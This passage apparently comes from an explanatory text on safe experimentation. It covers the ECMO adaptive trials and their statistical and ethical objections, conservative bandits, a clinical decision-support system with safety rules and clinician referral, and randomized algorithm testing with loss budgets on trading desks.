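In a second adaptive trial, researchers in Boston randomized babies until four had died on one treatment, then gave all later babies the other. Six of ten babies survived on conventional care, and 28 of 29 survived on ECMO. The statistician James Ware defended the trial. *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?* summarizes his argument that equal randomization would have given stronger evidence, but that it was wrong to continue it once the results strongly favoured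 one treatment.

#### Statistical objections

The Michigan trial provided almost no evidence about conventional care. Only one baby received it, and that baby died, which is compatible with a true survival rate anywhere from 0% to 97.5%. If ECMO made no difference and one of the 12 babies was going to die, the chance that it would be the baby on conventional care was one in 12, or about 8%. That is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, even before allowing for the trial's unusual design.

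Doctors had earlier evidence, and what the trial proved depends largely on how much weight they gave that evidence. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) starts from the belief that about 20% of such babies survive on conventional care. If the true survival rates were 80% with ECMO and 20% without, its best design would typically stop after two babies in each group. *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization* (2025) reanalyses the same 12 results and finds that stopping was sensible only for someone who already thought ECMO probably had an effect.

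Chance can also shift the assignment odds toward the worse treatment. *Efficient randomized-adaptive designs* (2009) found that play-the-winner assigned more babies to conventional care in 114 of 10,000 simulated ECMO trials, although ECMO was better. An uneven split also makes the comparison less precise. Splitting 200 patients 180 to 20 gives about the same precision as splitting 72 patients evenly.

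Changes over time can make two equally good treatments look different. Suppose a trial splits 100 patients evenly between treatments A and B in the first month, and 70% survive. A leads by chance, so the trial assigns 80 patients to A and 20 to B in the second month. Cases that month are milder, and 90 of the 100 patients survive. Overall survival is then 82% on A and 76% on B. Comparing patients within the same month removes this error, but leaves only 20 patients on B in the second month.

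#### Ethical objections

A trial that protects its own patients may fail to convince other doctors, and later patients are then harmed as a result. The Michigan design kept perhaps five babies off conventional care. In the 1990s, British researchers ran a larger trial that gave each baby equal odds of being assigned to either treatment. Of the 92 babies assigned to conventional care, 54 died, compared with 30 of the 93 assigned to ECMO. If the conventional care group had died at the same rate as the ECMO group, about 24 more babies would have lived.

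Adaptive odds don't settle the question of consent either. *Pediatric ECMO Research* notes that both American trials were controversial for how they sought consent and how they randomized. In Boston, doctors asked for consent only from the parents of babies assigned to ECMO.

According to *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (2020), the controversy led researchers to make little use of such designs over the next 20 years. The designs have since returned, notably in the cancer trials BATTLE and I-SPY 2. Nessari and Bozorgi-Amiri (2025), in *Prior-informed optimization of treatment recommendation via bandit algorithms*, cite a 2024 method that applies Thompson sampling to trials that randomize at each stage. A sensible adaptive trial would start by giving patients equal odds of each treatment, then keep every treatment's share above a minimum, such as 20%. This gives up some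 of the benefit to current patients to get a result that other doctors will believe.

### Guaranteeing most of the usual result

In a reinforcement learning *bandit* problem, the agent chooses repeatedly among the same options, and each choice affects only its own result. Yifan Wu, Roshan Shariff and colleagues (2016) studied *conservative bandits*, in which the agent may explore only while its total reward stays above a set share of what the standard option would have earned.

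Suppose standard care succeeds for 80% of patients, and a clinic promises at least 95% as many expected successes as standard care would give over the next 200 patients. Standard care would give 160, so the clinic must keep at least 152 and can lose at most eight. A new treatment might always fail, and each patient who received it would then lower the expected number of successes by 0.8. To be sure of keeping its promise, the clinic can therefore give the new treatment to at most 8 / 0.8 = 10 patients.

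The promise also has to hold after each patient, so the clinic can't treat those ten first. After t patients, of whom one received the new option, the worst case is 0.8 × (t − 1) successes, and the promise requires 0.76 × t. The worst case meets this requirement once t reaches 20, so the clinic can try the new option about once in every 20 patients.

The clinic can loosen the limit after good results. If nine of the first ten patients given the new option do well, its true success rate is probably at least 55%, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. Giving it to another patient would then reduce the expected number of successes by at most about 0.25, so the clinic could give it to 32 of the next 200 patients. The published algorithms check the results after every patient, which requires wider intervals, so they would loosen the limit more slowly.

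The guarantee is attractive because the clinic can state it before the experiment starts. But it limits the total number of extra failures and doesn't protect any individual patient. If success means survival, the guarantee allows eight extra deaths, which no ethics board should accept merely because the other 192 patients are unaffected. The same guarantee is reasonable if success means that someone takes a walk after a message.

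The limit also slows learning. Distinguishing a 90% success rate from an 80% one takes about 200 patients per group. If the clinic experiments on one patient in 20, it would need to treat about 4,000 patients to reach 200 in the experimental group, though good early results would shorten the wait.

### Blocked treatments and a simulated clinician

*Treatment Response Optimized Clinical Decision Support AI System via Digital Twin Simulation* (Qin, Sood and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines several of these limits while recommending treatments and learning in use. It starts with a policy learned from past patients using BCQ, the offline method that avoids rarely recorded actions. Fixed rules block treatments that are unsafe given a patient's vital signs or other drugs. Five networks estimate the value of each treatment, and if they disagree by more than a set amount, the system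 refers the case to a clinician. The system then learns from new results through frequent small updates.

The team tested the system on simulated patients and on past records of 587 people with ovarian cancer. No patient received treatment on its advice. For the referred cases, the team replaced the clinician with a model it had trained earlier to predict outcomes. The system referred 13% of the simulated cases and 40% of the cancer cases.

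On the cancer records, its policy scored 33.3, while the best of the four other methods scored 14.1. The team calculated these scores by running each policy in a patient model learned from the same kind of records, so the model's errors affect the scores. All five methods followed the safety rules every time, but the rules listed for cancer patients mostly concerned facts about the patient, such as age and stage of disease, so this result is little evidence of whether the treatments were safe.

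The main reason to involve a clinician is that a real doctor may notice something about a patient that the records omit. The model standing in for the clinician can't do this because it was trained on those records. The five networks learned from the same records, so confounding could lead them all to the same wrong answer, and the system would not refer the case. It also always recommends the treatment with the highest estimate, so it may never try a good treatment that has a low estimate.

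Cancer specialists who read the system's reports found its recommendations generally plausible, but Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested the system prospectively. The design combines reasonable safeguards, but nobody has shown that they work together on a ward.

### Experiments on a trading desk

A trading firm can run the equivalent of a randomized trial on its own orders. Without randomization, traders tend to give difficult orders to the algorithm they trust most, which makes it look more expensive than it is. Many firms therefore use an *algo wheel*, software that assigns each order to one of several execution algorithms. If the assignment is random and traders can't change it afterwards, differences in average cost reflect the algorithms rather than the difficulty of their orders.

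The firm should assign each whole order to a single algorithm and avoid running two algorithms on the same share at the same time, since each would move the price for the other. It should start with small orders and then test larger ones.

A *loss budget* is the most an experiment may lose before it is stopped. Suppose a desk handles 100 orders a day of $10 million each and sends a random 10% of them to a new algorithm for ten days. It will end the trial early if those orders cost over $500,000 more in total than they would have cost on average with the old algorithm. With the variation assumed earlier, 0.20% per order, an equally good algorithm would have only about a 1% chance of exceeding the limit. An algorithm that costs 0.05% more would have about a 55% chance of doing so within its 100 orders.

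The smaller the difference a firm wants to detect between algorithms, the larger the budget it needs. Detecting a difference of 0.01% takes about 6,300 orders per algorithm, and over that many orders, chance alone would use up a $500,000 budget about three times in four. A firm that can't afford a larger budget can rule out a bad algorithm but can't identify a slightly better one.

A larger test may still be worth running. Suppose the new algorithm is as likely to save 0.01% as to cost an extra 0.01%. Sending half of all orders to it for six months would gain or lose about $6.3 million, so the expected cost is zero. The firm can then keep the better algorithm, which would save about $25 million a year compared with the other.

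Investment policies are harder to test this way, because the pattern a policy relies on may fade during the years it takes to judge the policy. Trading a small live position limits the loss, but the firm may have to decide whether to continue well before the evidence is clear.

### Choosing between a fixed policy and limited exploration

A policy should stay fixed unless the proposed experiment meets all four of these conditions:

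- Competent doctors would accept every option for the patients involved, or the firm would accept every order being filled.
- The team can cap the total harm or loss beforehand, and has good reason to accept the worst case.
- Results will arrive soon enough to stop the experiment, and there will be enough of them to change the decision.
- The people who bear the risk have agreed to it, or an ethics board has approved a lawful exception.

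| Decision | What the rule suggests |
|---|---|
| When to send a phone prompt | Learn in use, with a limit on the number of prompts |
| When to add vasopressin in septic shock | Randomize between ordinary thresholds in many hospitals, as VASSPR did |
| Whether to try a dose that no doctor would choose | Keep the policy fixed |
| Which algorithm should sell shares | Randomize a share of orders, within a loss budget |
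| Whether to change an investment policy that uses borrowed money | Keep the policy fixed until the firm can test the change at a small size without borrowing |

Medical treatment and automated trading differ most clearly on the fourth condition. A trading firm can offset its losses on some orders with gains on others, but a patient who dies in the group given the worse treatment does not benefit from the other group's better results.

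When an experiment ends, the team can freeze the better policy and put it through the usual approval for an update. It should also decide when to compare policies again. For a trading policy, that may be in a few months. A hospital might wait until a new drug arrives or its patients change, but if it never makes another comparison, it could repeat the mistake that CAST uncovered.
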